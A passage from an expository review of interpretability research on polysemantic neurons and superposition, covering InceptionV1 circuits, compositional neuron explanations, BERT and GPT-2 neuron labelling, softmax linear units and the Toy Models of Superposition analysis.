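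Olah and colleagues concluded that polysemantic neurons are "in some sense, deliberate". The network had already separated cars from dogs before mixing them in the same neurons, so an inability to separate them could not explain the mixing. They proposed that the network benefits from mixing because it frees neurons for more important tasks. As long as cars and dogs do not appear together, a later layer can still recover the dog feature accurately, and the car feature needs no neuron of its own. They called this mixing superposition.

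A made-up example shows how the recovery could work. Suppose a left-facing dog raises neuron A by 1, a right-facing dog raises neuron B by 1, and a car raises both by 1. The next layer can compute A − B for a left-facing dog, B − A for a right-facing dog and A + B − 1 for a car, each followed by a ReLU. If only one of the three is present, its readout is 1 and the other two are 0, so two neurons carry three features. If a car appears beside a left-facing dog, the next layer still detects both, but the car's readout is 2 instead of 1. Two dogs facing opposite ways give A = 1 and B = 1, the same pattern as a car. How well the scheme works therefore depends on how often the two dogs appear together, as well as how often cars appear with dogs.

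The essay describes superposition as a circuit spreading a feature across many neurons, "presumably to pack more features" into the neurons available. Packing is only the presumed reason here, but Elhage and colleagues later made it part of the definition. By that definition, the car circuit alone does not establish superposition, because the features might merely be rotated, like the snouts and wheels of the first section.

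### Other ways to get the same circuit

By 2018, one explanation for polysemantic units was that training had failed to separate the concepts. The car circuit rules this out in its own case, because the network had separated them one layer earlier. The argument also draws on the weights, so it is less open to the suspicion that the visualisation method had created the mixture.

The circuit is much weaker evidence about why the mixing occurred. The inference holds only if mixing is better for the network than copying, but the circuit would look the same if mixing were merely harmless. Before training, every dog unit in mixed4d has small random weights on the units before it, including whichever one becomes the car detector. Training reduces those weights only if they make the output worse. If later layers can cope with a little car signal in the dog units, it may stay there. *Neurons Speak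 in Ranges* (2025) cites theoretical work showing that the starting weights can make neurons polysemantic even in networks with capacity to spare. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) summarises the same view, describing polysemanticity that arises incidentally during training.

The architecture may also contribute. Many units in InceptionV1 receive their input through a bottleneck, a step that first reduces the previous layer to fewer channels. Olah and colleagues multiplied the two steps together and displayed the result as one set of weights, noting that this ignores a ReLU in between. Because the bottleneck has fewer channels, the combined weights cannot all be set independently. A dog unit might therefore have a weight on the car detector because removing it would disturb more important weights. This would still be a shortage of space, but in the bottleneck rather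 than in mixed4d.

Or the mixture might be useful, because cars and dogs are both compact objects that stand out from a background, and a later layer might use a signal that covers both. In that case the dog units would be multifaceted in the glossary's sense, and an observer would have missed what the triggers share.

Olah and colleagues argued that circuits are falsifiable, since anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change if its weights are edited. One could choose between these accounts in this way, by deleting the weights from the car detector to the dog units. If the network became much worse at recognising cars, that would suggest later layers use the car signal in the dog units, and if little changed, the signal would look like a leftover. They did not report this test for the car circuit or follow the signal beyond mixed4d to find a unit that recovers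 dogs or cars from the mixture.

One circuit is also weak evidence of how common the pattern is. Two earlier observations fit the packing account, though neither is decisive. Olah and Schubert wrote in their notes that neurons reacting to unrelated concepts start to appear in mixed4d, the same layer where the car signal spreads out. Bau and colleagues found more concept detectors when they widened AlexNet's fifth layer.

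Later work on the same network supports the idea that at least some of its polysemantic neurons are mixtures of simpler features. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, used sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to rewrite a layer's activations as sparse sums of directions. Olah and colleagues had catalogued a neuron in mixed3b that responds to curves in two very different orientations. Gorton's method split it mainly into three features, one for each orientation and one for both. She suspected that the third was an error. When she retrained with a stronger penalty on activity, it shrank and the two single-curve features grew. A stronger penalty favours describing each curve with one feature instead of two, so the penalty itself may account for part of this result. The neuron is also in an early layer, well before the car circuit.

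### Twenty-five connections through one weight

Olah and colleagues tried to explain neural networks by reading their weights, so they called polysemantic neurons a major challenge that significantly limited their ability to reason about the networks. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 connections that nobody can consider individually.

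Imagine that 4e:55 has a weight of 0.5 on a later neuron that responds to lions and trucks. Ignoring 4e:55's response to legs, the weight carries signals from cats to lions, cats to trucks, cars to lions and cars to trucks. The cat-to-lion and car-to-truck signals make sense, but the other two are false, and weights from other neurons would have to cancel them. Researchers can't tell from the weight which connection training was strengthening, and changing the weight alters all four. The combinations also multiply with depth, so a path through three neurons with five meanings each has 125 possible readings.

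Olah and colleagues thought they could still describe each trigger of a polysemantic neuron separately and reason about its circuits to some extent. Researchers who later returned to InceptionV1 described the problem as more serious. Gorton called polysemantic neurons a roadblock for neuron-based circuit analysis, and Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, wrote that these neurons had limited the original work in the later layers. He found readable features in mixed4a to mixed4e, the layers around the car circuit, but mostly described animal features and did not re-examine that circuit.

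The essay briefly mentions "unfolding" a network to turn its polysemantic neurons into pure features, or training networks that have no polysemantic neurons in the first place, as possible remedies. If Olah and colleagues were right about the cause, an unfolded network would need more neurons than the original, and a network trained not to share neurons between features would have to be larger or give up some features. They noted that research on disentangled representations studied essentially the same problem but concentrated on known features in generative models. A later method, *PURE* (2024), comes close to unfolding for single neurons. For example, it splits a neuron that responds to mazes and hairy dogs into two "virtual" neurons, one for each.

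When the essay appeared, a summary posted for AI alignment researchers, also titled *Zoom In*, presented the essay's three claims as a foundation for a new field and did not mention polysemantic neurons. But one commenter worried that researchers might learn to tell good stories about 95 per cent of a network's weights and miss something important in the remaining 5 per cent.

### Describing neurons with formulas

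*Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, June 2020) differed from the essay in how it handled neurons that respond to several things. It kept the neuron as the unit of analysis but gave it a more detailed description. Network Dissection had given each unit one concept from a list. Mu and Andreas combined concepts with AND, OR and NOT, and looked for the combination whose image regions best matched those where the unit was most active.

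They could not try every formula, so they used a beam search. It starts with the ten single concepts that score highest on intersection over union, extends each with every other concept, keeps the ten best results, and repeats until the formulas reach a maximum length. They applied this to the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, an image network trained to recognise places. Network Dissection labelled unit 106 "bullring", but the longer formula included pitches, baseball fields and tennis courts and excluded football fields. The unit's score rose from 0.05 to 0.17.

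Across all the units, the average score rose from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with up to ten. Some of this rise was guaranteed, because a search that allows longer formulas can still choose the best short one. The descriptions also remain rough. If a unit's regions and the formula's outlines cover equal areas, the scores mean that about 11 and 18 per cent of each area overlaps. Mu and Andreas thought the remainder might be noise, or concepts missing from their dataset. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) points out that a beam search may miss the best formula. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) point out in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* that the formulas describe only a neuron's highest activations.

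Mu and Andreas then inspected 128 randomly chosen units by hand, which gave one of the first estimates of how common polysemantic neurons are in such a layer.

| What the unit responds to | Units | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Related concepts | 50 | Towers, or bathrooms |
| Concepts with unrelated names but a shared appearance | 28 | Cradles, buses and fire escapes, which all have vertical rails |
| A narrower version of one concept | 10 | Water that is not blue |
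| At least some unrelated concepts | 40 | Clean rooms, ice and igloos |

By this count, 31 per cent of the units were polysemantic, but the figure depends on the observer. The formulas of the 28 units in the second row look like lists of unrelated things, and Mu and Andreas counted these units as meaningful only because they noticed something in the pictures that the dataset had no label for. An observer who missed the rails would have counted that unit as polysemantic, and a more inventive one might have found a common theme in some of the 40.

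They also showed that a unit's extra triggers can affect the network's output. One unit that contributes strongly to the answer "clean room" also detects ice and igloos. When they pasted an igloo into a picture of a corridor, the network changed its answer from "corridor" to "clean room". The unit's weight to that answer applies whichever trigger activates the unit, as expected from the essay's argument about 25 connections, and here nothing cancelled the false signal. Pasting in an igloo did not work on other networks, so the pairing of igloos with clean rooms seems to be an accident of this one. Packing could explain the pairing, since igloos and corridors rarely appear together and the mistake adds little to the training loss, but it could equally be a harmless leftover.

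The image network tended to be more accurate when neurons that were easy to describe, meaning those with high-scoring formulas, were active (a correlation of 0.31). Mu and Andreas found the reverse (−0.60) in a network that judges whether one sentence follows from another. Its formulas combined words, parts of speech and the overlap between the sentences, so a neuron that fitted one well was probably relying on a shortcut. One such neuron responded to the word "nobody" in the second sentence, and adding the word could make the network answer that the sentences contradicted each other.

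Mu and Andreas acknowledged that explaining neurons one at a time cannot detect a concept distributed over several. If their search were applied to the units in mixed4d that receive the car signal, it might well return "dog OR car" for each one. The formulas would describe the units accurately, but the car feature would appear only as an extra term in each dog unit's formula.

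## Neurons in language models resist a single description, 2020 to mid-2022

Olah and colleagues thought that most neurons in InceptionV1 were understandable, and that units like the one that responded to both cats and cars were exceptions. In language models, most neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things in this way. By 2022, researchers at the AI company Anthropic, where Olah now worked, regarded polysemantic neurons as a major obstacle to explaining such models.

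A transformer divides its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector for each one. Every layer takes this vector as input and adds its result to it, so the vector at any depth is the sum of the original vector and everything earlier layers have added. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Attention layers copy information from one token's vector to another's. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, also called feed-forward layers, process each token's vector separately. An MLP layer multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, usually four times as long. It then applies a nonlinear function to each number and multiplies the result by a second matrix, which returns it to the original length. The numbers in the longer list are the model's neurons.

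### Keys and values

Geva and her co-authors proposed a simple way to read the two matrices. According to Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, an MLP layer's output is, apart from a constant,

Σᵢ ReLU(x · kᵢ) vᵢ

Here x is the incoming vector, and each neuron i has a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ, both vectors of the same length as x. The dot product of x and kᵢ determines how active the neuron is, and the neuron adds vᵢ to the residual stream when it is active.

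"Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories" (2021) studied a 16-layer language model trained on Wikipedia text, with 4,096 neurons in each MLP layer. It sampled ten neurons at random from each layer and computed each neuron's activation on every prefix of every sentence in the training set. The sentence "I love dogs", for example, has the prefixes "I", "I love" and "I love dogs". A graduate student in language processing read the 25 prefixes that activated each neuron most, described every pattern that at least three of them shared, and labeled each pattern shallow (such as ending in the same word) or semantic (such as a common topic).

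The students found at least one pattern for each of the 160 neurons, and an average of 3.6 per neuron. Between 65 and 80 per cent of the prefixes fitted at least one pattern. Shallow patterns dominated the first nine layers, and semantic ones were more common in later layers.

The patterns counted in the figure of 3.6 can overlap, so a typical neuron does not necessarily have 3.6 unrelated meanings. Geva and colleagues printed all 25 prefixes for one neuron, and 21 of them end in the word "press", meaning variously to push a button, the news media or a wrestling move. The student recorded two patterns, "ends with the word 'press'" and "press/news related", although three of the four prefixes with the second pattern also have the first. The neuron therefore counts as having two patterns even though one description covers nearly all its prefixes. The figure could also be too low, because 25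 prefixes are a tiny sample of what activates a neuron in a training set of over 100 million tokens. The students did not read random sets of prefixes for comparison, so it is hard to know how many patterns they would have found in those.

The values were harder to interpret. Geva and colleagues converted each one into a ranking of possible next words, and compared the top word with the one that had actually followed the neuron's strongest prefix. The two almost never matched in the first ten layers. In later layers they matched for up to 3.5 per cent of neurons, which is far above chance (0.0004 per cent) but leaves most neurons unexplained. Hundreds of neurons in a layer were active for a typical prefix, and in at least 68 per cent of cases the layer's top word was not the top word of any of its neurons. So even a correct label for every neuron would not show directly what the layer does.

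### A different meaning on each dataset

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) also labelled units by their strongest examples, but repeated the procedure on several collections of text. They represented each sentence by the 768-coordinate vector that BERT's final layer computes for a marker at the start of the sentence, and called each coordinate a neuron.

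Among questions from the website Quora, those that most activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs, such as Eric Clapton's "Angel". In passages from Wikipedia, the sentences that most activated it described events on particular dates, such as an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber in September 1940. In novels, they were about people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Anyone who used only one of these collections would have confidently given the neuron a clear label.

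To find out how common this was, they showed annotators ten sentences at a time without saying how they had chosen them.

| The ten sentences were | Both annotators saw a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The strongest for one neuron | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| The strongest for a random direction | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Chosen at random | 14% | 48% | 38% |

Across four collections of text, the annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron. Random directions looked as meaningful as neurons, and Szegedy and colleagues had concluded the same about image networks.

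Bolukbasi and colleagues attributed the illusion mainly to the geometry of the vectors. BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors, and different collections of text occupy different regions of the space. Suppose that, in two dimensions, questions about songs in one collection lie near (3, 5), sentences with dates in another lie near (3, −5), and everything else in both collections lies further left. Sorting by the first coordinate then puts songs at the top of one collection and dates at the top of the other, even if that coordinate represents neither. The apparent theme comes from whichever cluster happens to lie furthest along the direction.

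They tested both parts of this account. A simple linear classifier could tell with high accuracy which collection a sentence came from. The top sentences also tended to lie closer together, relative to their nearest neighbours, when annotators saw a pattern than when they did not. This result is less decisive, because the sentences would also cluster if the direction represented their common theme. The annotators themselves were a third cause, since one reported 0.56 patterns per direction and another 1.6.

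Some directions did keep their meaning across collections. Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted each collection's sentences into five groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether a word became steadily more or less common from group to group. This happened for 23 to 30 per cent of neuron–word pairs in any one collection, against 1.7 per cent by chance. Only 1.9 per cent of pairs passed in all four collections, but that is still far more than chance would produce across all four. Bolukbasi and colleagues inferred that BERT has both global directions and directions that are meaningful only within one kind of text, and that lists of top sentences are a poor way to tell them apart.

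Their "neurons" were coordinates of a vector, not neurons in an MLP layer. BERT does not apply a nonlinear function to each coordinate of this vector, so there is little reason to expect the coordinates to be more meaningful than random directions. Network Dissection had found neurons to be much more meaningful than random directions in a layer that does apply such a function. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether MLP neurons are polysemantic, but its warning about top examples applies to MLP neurons too. Geva and colleagues, for example, had looked for patterns only in Wikipedia.

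### A crowded residual stream

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) explained why the coordinates of the residual stream should have no special meaning. Every layer takes its input from the stream through one matrix and adds its output through another, so the stream, like the word vectors in the first section, has no privileged basis.

Trained models do not match this argument perfectly. Caples, writing on the forum LessWrong, noted that the stream's coordinates vary widely in scale, which the theory does not predict. After ruling out several other causes, Anthropic suspected Adam, the usual training algorithm, which rescales updates separately for each coordinate. Training may therefore favour some coordinates even though the architecture does not.

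Elhage and colleagues also argued that the stream must be crowded. An MLP layer usually has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. At layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the earlier layers have 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and all of them must use it to pass information to later layers, which the paper described as communicating "in superposition". They also found hints that some neurons clear space by removing what earlier layers have written. These neurons have output weights that point almost opposite to their input weights, so they subtract the signal that activates them. But having more neurons than dimensions doesn't prove that features overlap unless the neurons' outputs are largely independent of one another.

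Elhage and colleagues reported "much less success" with MLP layers, which they called a major weakness, and removed them from the small models they studied. In a model with only attention layers, they could multiply the weights along each path from input to output, and so describe the whole computation in terms of words. One cannot multiply through the nonlinear function in an MLP layer, so understanding the weights on either side of the layer requires knowing what its neurons represent.

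### Memory without variable names

In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, an informal essay of June 2022, Olah called the meaning of neurons arguably the central question, whereas researchers had tended to treat it as one interesting question among many. He compared interpreting a network to working out what a compiled computer program does without its source code. The network's weights correspond to the program's instructions, its architecture to the processor that runs them, and its activations to the program's memory.

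A reader learns very little from the instruction y = x + 5 without knowing what x and y stand for. In a compiled program, the variables have lost their names, and the reader must also work out which parts of memory hold which variable. Suppose a program stores two numbers between 0 and 15 in one byte, as 16 times the first plus the second, so that 2 and 5 become 37. Adding 16 to the byte raises the first number from 2 to 3, but someone who reads the byte as a single quantity sees only 37 turn into 53. Similarly, a weight in a neural network describes how one activation affects another, and it is hard to interpret until someone has divided the activations into parts that make sense separately. Olah therefore thought that researchers had to find a meaningful basis before they could explain the weights.

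Another reason to start with the parts is that the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with input length, so nobody can understand a network by testing every case. A program can have just as many cases, but people can understand it because its instructions are a finite description of them all. Olah hoped that a network's weights could be such a description too. He thought that modules would help, but that a program divided into modules would still be baffling if its memory did not divide into variables.

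Ordinary programs mostly keep one thing in each byte, partly because processors have instructions that work on whole bytes. Olah argued that a function such as a ReLU similarly encourages a network to give each feature its own neuron. Polysemantic neurons correspond to an awkward memory layout, and he thought they made a network much harder to understand, though not impossible. The packed byte in the example is easier to untangle than superposition, since no information is lost and one rule separates the two numbers. It resembles the rotated snouts and wheels of the first section, where choosing the right axes is enough to separate the features.

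### Softmax linear units

Elhage and Olah were also among the researchers who tried to make neurons readable by changing how a model is built. They expected this to be easier than disentangling the features afterwards. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, published on the same day as Olah's essay, replaced the nonlinear function in the MLP layers of a transformer with a new one, called SoLU:

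SoLU(x)ᵢ = xᵢ · exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ)

Here x is the list of numbers that enter the layer's neurons. The fraction, called the softmax, is always positive and adds up to 1 over all the neurons, so a larger share for one neuron leaves a smaller total share for the rest. GeLU, the function most language models used at the time, also multiplies each number by a factor between 0 and 1, but that factor depends only on the number itself. An example with four neurons shows the difference.

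| Numbers entering the neurons | After GeLU | After SoLU |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 0, 0, 0 | 4.00, 0, 0, 0 | 3.79, 0, 0, 0 |
| 2, 2, 2, 2 | 1.95, 1.95, 1.95, 1.95 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 |
| 4, 1, 4, 1 | 4.00, 0.84, 4.00, 0.84 | 1.90, 0.02, 1.90, 0.02 |

The input vectors in the top two rows have the same length, but the first lies along a single neuron and the second is spread evenly over four. GeLU leaves both almost unchanged. SoLU keeps 95 per cent of the first vector's length and 25 per cent of the second's, so a feature spread over many neurons loses most of its signal. In the bottom row, strongly active neurons also suppress weakly active ones, which removes much of the low-level activity that overlapping features would cause. Training with SoLU therefore favours features that align with neurons.

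The change made neurons look much more readable, but it hurt performance. A model with SoLU performed about as well as a standard model 30 to 50 per cent smaller, and the loss was worse for larger models. Elhage and colleagues recovered nearly all of the lost performance by following SoLU with LayerNorm, a step that rescales a layer's activations to a standard size. They compared models with one to 64 layers, the largest with 50 billion weights. With LayerNorm added, each SoLU model performed like a standard model between 5 per cent smaller and 5 per cent larger. Neither design was consistently better on tests such as arithmetic and factual questions.

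### Rating 660 neurons

To measure how interpretable neurons were, Elhage and colleagues randomly chose 60 from each of five standard models and 60 from each of the matching SoLU models. Some of the researchers judged the neurons without knowing which kind of model each came from. For each neuron, a judge spent one or two minutes reading about 20 passages that strongly activated it, with its activations highlighted. The judge marked the neuron as interpretable if a single rule or category, such as the word "apple" or any phrase about music, explained at least 80 per cent of its strongest activations.

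In models with 1 to 40 layers, the judges marked roughly 35 per cent of standard neurons and 60 per cent of SoLU neurons as interpretable. In the 64-layer model, the figures were 33 and 42 per cent, a difference of about five neurons out of the 60 rated from each model, which could easily be chance. Elhage and colleagues suggested that neurons in larger models might represent more sophisticated concepts, which judges would often miss in one or two minutes of reading. They also rated 60 neurons from a 16-layer model that had the extra LayerNorm but not SoLU. Its score fell about halfway between those of the standard and SoLU models, so some of the gain did not depend on SoLU.

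About two in three neurons in the standard models failed a fairly lenient reading test, which is the closest thing in this work to a measure of how common unreadable neurons are in a language model. That is about twice the share of units that Mu and Andreas had judged polysemantic in an image network, although the two counts used different standards and a neuron can fail the reading test for reasons other than polysemanticity.

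One judge was stricter than the other two about small activations, and for this judge the share rose from about 20 to 60 per cent, compared with 40 to 60 for the others. The test's main weakness turned out to be its poor coverage of small activations. Elhage and colleagues later added a note saying that they had become more pessimistic about the measure because, like the top pictures for image units, it covers only a neuron's strongest responses. This matters particularly for SoLU, which enlarges the gap between strong and weak activations, so a model could score well merely because a neuron's other meanings had been pushed below the level that the judges saw.

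The researchers nevertheless found neurons they had failed to find in standard models, especially in the first MLP layer. In early layers, one neuron responded to the word "die" in German, another in Dutch and a third in Afrikaans, but none of the three responded to it in English. A neuron in a middle layer responded to numbers only when they were counts of people. In a one-layer model, where neurons affect the prediction directly, the researchers could also check a neuron's label against its effect on the output. One neuron that was active on base64, a way of writing computer data as apparently random letters, raised the probability of mixed-case fragments and lowered that of common English words. Some neurons in small models also seemed to split in larger ones. A single neuron for hexadecimal text became several neurons for particular hexadecimal characters, as one might expect if larger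 models could represent more features with their own neurons.

### Features that LayerNorm let through

The repair that restored performance may also have restored some of the superposition. LayerNorm divides a layer's activations by a measure of their overall size, so multiplying all of them by the same factor has no effect on its output. The denominator in SoLU is such a factor, because it is the same for every neuron in the layer. It therefore cancels out, leaving

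LN(SoLU(x)) = LN(x · exp(x))

So competition within the softmax changes the activations that researchers look at, but not what the rest of the model receives. SoLU shrinks a feature that is spread over many neurons, but LayerNorm scales it up again if nothing else in the layer is strongly active.

Some pressure to align features with neurons remains after LayerNorm. Two neurons with inputs of 4 and 1 have outputs in a ratio of about 80 to 1 after x · exp(x), so a strong feature on one neuron still overwhelms weaker ones. Elhage and colleagues suggested that the model ends up with two tiers of features. Features aligned with neurons dominate when present, so the rest matter only when the aligned ones are absent.

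They looked for signs of this in a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right", especially as descriptions of body parts. One of them sorted about a thousand examples from across the neuron's activation range by whether they fitted this description. Among weak activations, unrelated examples were much more common after LayerNorm than before it, as expected if LayerNorm let the other features through. But the check covered one neuron, and the sorter knew which examples were which.

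SoLU made more neurons readable, but Elhage and colleagues warned that the remaining features might be harder to study than in an ordinary model. They also warned that someone who looked only at the activations before LayerNorm could wrongly believe they had understood everything.

They also thought the experiment offered the first real evidence, though circumstantial, that superposition causes polysemantic neurons. If a network stores more features than it has neurons, forcing features onto single neurons should hurt its performance, and letting them overlap again should restore it. Both happened, but they had first added LayerNorm to fix problems with activation scale and training, and it may have helped partly by fixing those problems. SoLU shrinks activations even when features do not overlap, as in the 4, 1, 4, 1 example. The experiment also did not count features, so it could not show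 that the network had more features than neurons.

### Labelling every neuron in GPT-2

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 write a short explanation of each of the 307,200 MLP neurons in the largest version of GPT-2. They scored each explanation by simulating the neuron's activations from the explanation alone and comparing them with the real ones.

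Only 5,203 neurons, or 1.7 per cent, had an explanation that captured more than half of the variance in their activations, according to the essay *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*. The other 98 per cent are not necessarily polysemantic, because a low score can also come from a poor explanation. OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement of the work that GPT-4 gave worse explanations than humans, and that scores rose with more capable explainers. The method also worked less well on larger models, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI*. Explanations scored better for models trained with different activation functions, which fits the SoLU result.

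Some of the explanations that scored well may not have been right either. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tested the same labels in two ways. It checked whether a neuron was active on all the texts that mentioned the concept in its label and on no others, and whether changing the neuron's activation affected how the model handled the concept. Even the labels GPT-4 was most confident in had high error rates, and changing the neurons' activations had little or no effect on how the model handled the concepts.

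## Toy Models of Superposition, September 2022

The SoLU experiment altered language models whose features nobody knew. Three months later, in *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues instead made up the features themselves, trained networks too small to give each feature its own dimension, and read the weights to see what had happened to each one. This let them test whether training ever leads a network to represent more features than it has dimensions, which the car circuit, the word vectors and SoLU had left open.

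### The set-up

Each input x is a list of n numbers, and each number is one feature. Feature i is zero with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The network compresses the n numbers into m, where m is smaller than n, and then tries to reproduce the original list. There are two versions:

h = Wx, x′ = WᵀWx + b (linear model)

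h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b) (ReLU model)

W is a table of weights with one column for each feature. Column Wᵢ is the direction of feature i in the m-dimensional space, and a column of zeros means the network has dropped the feature. Wᵀ is the same table with its rows and columns swapped, so multiplying h by Wᵀ takes the dot product of h with every feature's direction, as in the example of snouts and wheels. The bias b adds to each readout its own adjustable number.

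*Thoughts on Toy Models of Superposition*, a blog post that explains the paper, points out that Wᵀ would undo W exactly if the columns of W were perpendicular vectors of length 1, so reusing W in the decoder is sensible when the columns are nearly perpendicular. Reusing W also makes the result easy to inspect, because the entry in row i and column j of WᵀW is the overlap between the directions of features i and j. A 1 on the diagonal means that the network represents the feature, and a nonzero number elsewhere means that two features interfere. For a dropped feature, the bias can supply the average value as a guess. For the others, a negative bias can remove weak false signals.

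Training minimises the squared error, weighted by each feature's importance Iᵢ:

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

Importance represents how much a feature would help a real network with its task. For example, a floppy-ear detector is very useful to a classifier that distinguishes dog breeds.

This set-up assumes that features are sparse, that they outnumber the neurons, and that some matter more than others. To support the second assumption, Elhage and colleagues observed that large language models contain information about little-known people, and presumably about more such people than the models have neurons. This makes the assumption plausible but doesn't measure the number of features.

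The paper's simplest demonstration has five features of decreasing importance and two dimensions. When the features are always active, the ReLU model gives the two most important ones a dimension each and drops the rest. At 80 per cent sparsity, it represents four features as two pairs pointing in opposite directions, and drops the fifth. At 90 per cent, it represents all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon. Larger networks, with 20 features in 5 dimensions and 80 in 20, behave similarly. As sparsity rises, the less important features begin to overlap first.

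### Why the linear model never overlaps its features

The linear model always kept the m most important features, whatever the sparsity. To explain this, Elhage and colleagues adapted an earlier analysis of networks without activation functions, in which the loss is roughly

L ≈ Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wⱼ · Wᵢ)²

*Toy Models of Superposition* calls the first sum feature benefit. Each feature has a term in this sum, which falls from Iᵢ to zero as the length of the feature's direction grows from 0 to 1. The second sum is interference, which penalises every pair of directions that overlap.

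With two features and one dimension, a direction is just a number, so suppose that W = [1, w]. The first feature is fully represented, and w shows how far the second is. Feature benefit contributes I₂(1 − w²)² and interference contributes (I₁ + I₂)w², which add up to

I₂ + (I₁ − I₂)w² + I₂w⁴

If the first feature is at least as important as the second, this is smallest when w is zero, because representing the second feature adds more error than it removes. Larger linear models also never benefit from representing more features than they have dimensions.

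The ReLU changes the second sum. Elhage and colleagues split the loss by how many features are active. With 20 features at 99 per cent sparsity, 91 per cent of the inputs that contain any feature contain exactly one, so that case dominates. When only feature i is active, the error it causes in feature j is

Iⱼ ReLU(Wⱼ · Wᵢ xᵢ + bⱼ)²

As in the triangle of the first section, negative interference causes no error as long as features appear alone. A negative bias can also cancel small positive interference. In the pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and overlap by 0.31. If all five directions were lengthened to 1.2 and every bias were set to −0.45, a feature at full strength would still read 1.45 − 0.45 = 1, and its neighbours would read 0.45 − 0.45 = 0. But a feature at half strength would read 0.28 instead of 0.5.

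### Two features in one dimension

The first section compared storing two on-off features in one neuron with keeping only one of them. Elhage and colleagues analyzed a version of this case in which features vary in strength and importance. Here p = 1 − S is the probability that a feature is active, and the bias is omitted.

If W = [1, 0], the network reproduces the first feature perfectly and always outputs zero for the second. The second feature is active with probability p, and the average square of a random number between 0 and 1 is 1/3, so the loss is p·I₂/3.

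If W = [1, −1], then h = x₁ − x₂, and the readouts are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). Elhage and colleagues call this solution antipodal, because the two directions are opposite. Both readouts are exact unless both features are active, in which case each is wrong by the smaller of the two strengths. For example, strengths of 0.8 and 0.3 give h = 0.5 and readouts of 0.5 and 0, each wrong by 0.3. Both features are active with probability p², and the square of the smaller of two random numbers between 0 and 1 averages 1/6, so the loss is p²(I₁ + I₂)/6.

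The antipodal solution therefore has the lower loss when

p < 2I₂/(I₁ + I₂)

If the first feature has an importance of 1 and the second 0.1, the threshold is 2/11, or about 0.18.

| Probability that a feature is active | Loss if the network drops feature 2 | Loss of the antipodal solution |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0167 | 0.0458 |
| 2/11 | 0.0061 | 0.0061 |
| 0.05 | 0.0017 | 0.0005 |
| 0.01 | 0.00033 | 0.00002 |

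Dropping a feature adds loss proportional to p, and sharing a dimension adds loss proportional to p², so sharing gives the lower loss once features are rare enough. The threshold depends on how unequal the features are in importance. If the second feature is half as important as the first, sharing is better when p is below 0.67, and if they are equally important, sharing is better at any sparsity. If the second feature is more important, the alternative to sharing is to drop the first, and the same formula applies with the importances swapped.

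The second feature's weight in the best of these solutions jumps between 0 and −1 at the threshold. Elhage and colleagues call this a phase change, using the term loosely for any discontinuous change. The lowest achievable loss varies continuously with p, but its slope changes suddenly where the two curves cross, as in a first-order transition in physics. To check the theory, they trained ten networks at each of many combinations of p (from 1 to 0.01) and importance of the second feature (from 0.1 to 10), discarded the worst of each ten and averaged the rest. The trained networks showed the same regions as the theory, with a blurred patch where the regions met.

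Tom McGrath, a researcher at DeepMind, explained the blur in a comment published with the paper. He solved the two-feature case exactly, without restricting the weights to a few fixed values, and found that in places the best weights change smoothly with sparsity. In the example above, at the threshold of 2/11, W = [1, −0.5] has a loss about 3 per cent lower than either fixed solution. Part of the sharpness therefore comes from comparing only a few candidate solutions.

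McGrath also found another solution, in which both weights are about 0.71. Both readouts are then the average of the two features, so the network no longer distinguishes them. He called this regime "confused feature" and found it where both features are important and not very sparse. For two features of importance 1, its loss is p/3 − p²/4, which is lower than the antipodal solution's p²/3 when p is above 4/7. A network that keeps one feature and uses a bias to output the mean value of the other has the same loss, so blending the features makes up for the missing bias. The change between the antipodal and the blended solution did appear abrupt.

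### Shapes

To see how features share many dimensions, Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions at different levels of sparsity. They estimated how many features each network had learned by summing the squared lengths of its feature directions, since the squared length is close to 1 for a learned feature and close to 0 for a dropped one. Dividing 30 by this total gives the average number of dimensions per feature. They expected this average to fall steadily as features became sparser, but it stayed at one half over a wide range, because the features formed antipodal pairs, in which two features share a dimension by pointing in opposite directions.

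For a closer look, they defined the dimensionality of a single feature:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

Here Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ rescaled to length 1. The numerator measures how strongly the network represents the feature, and the denominator measures how much all the features, including this one, lie along its direction. A feature with a dimension to itself has a dimensionality of 1. In an antipodal pair the denominator is 1 + 1, which gives 1/2. In the triangle of snouts, wheels and leaves it is 1 + 0.25 + 0.25, which gives 2/3.

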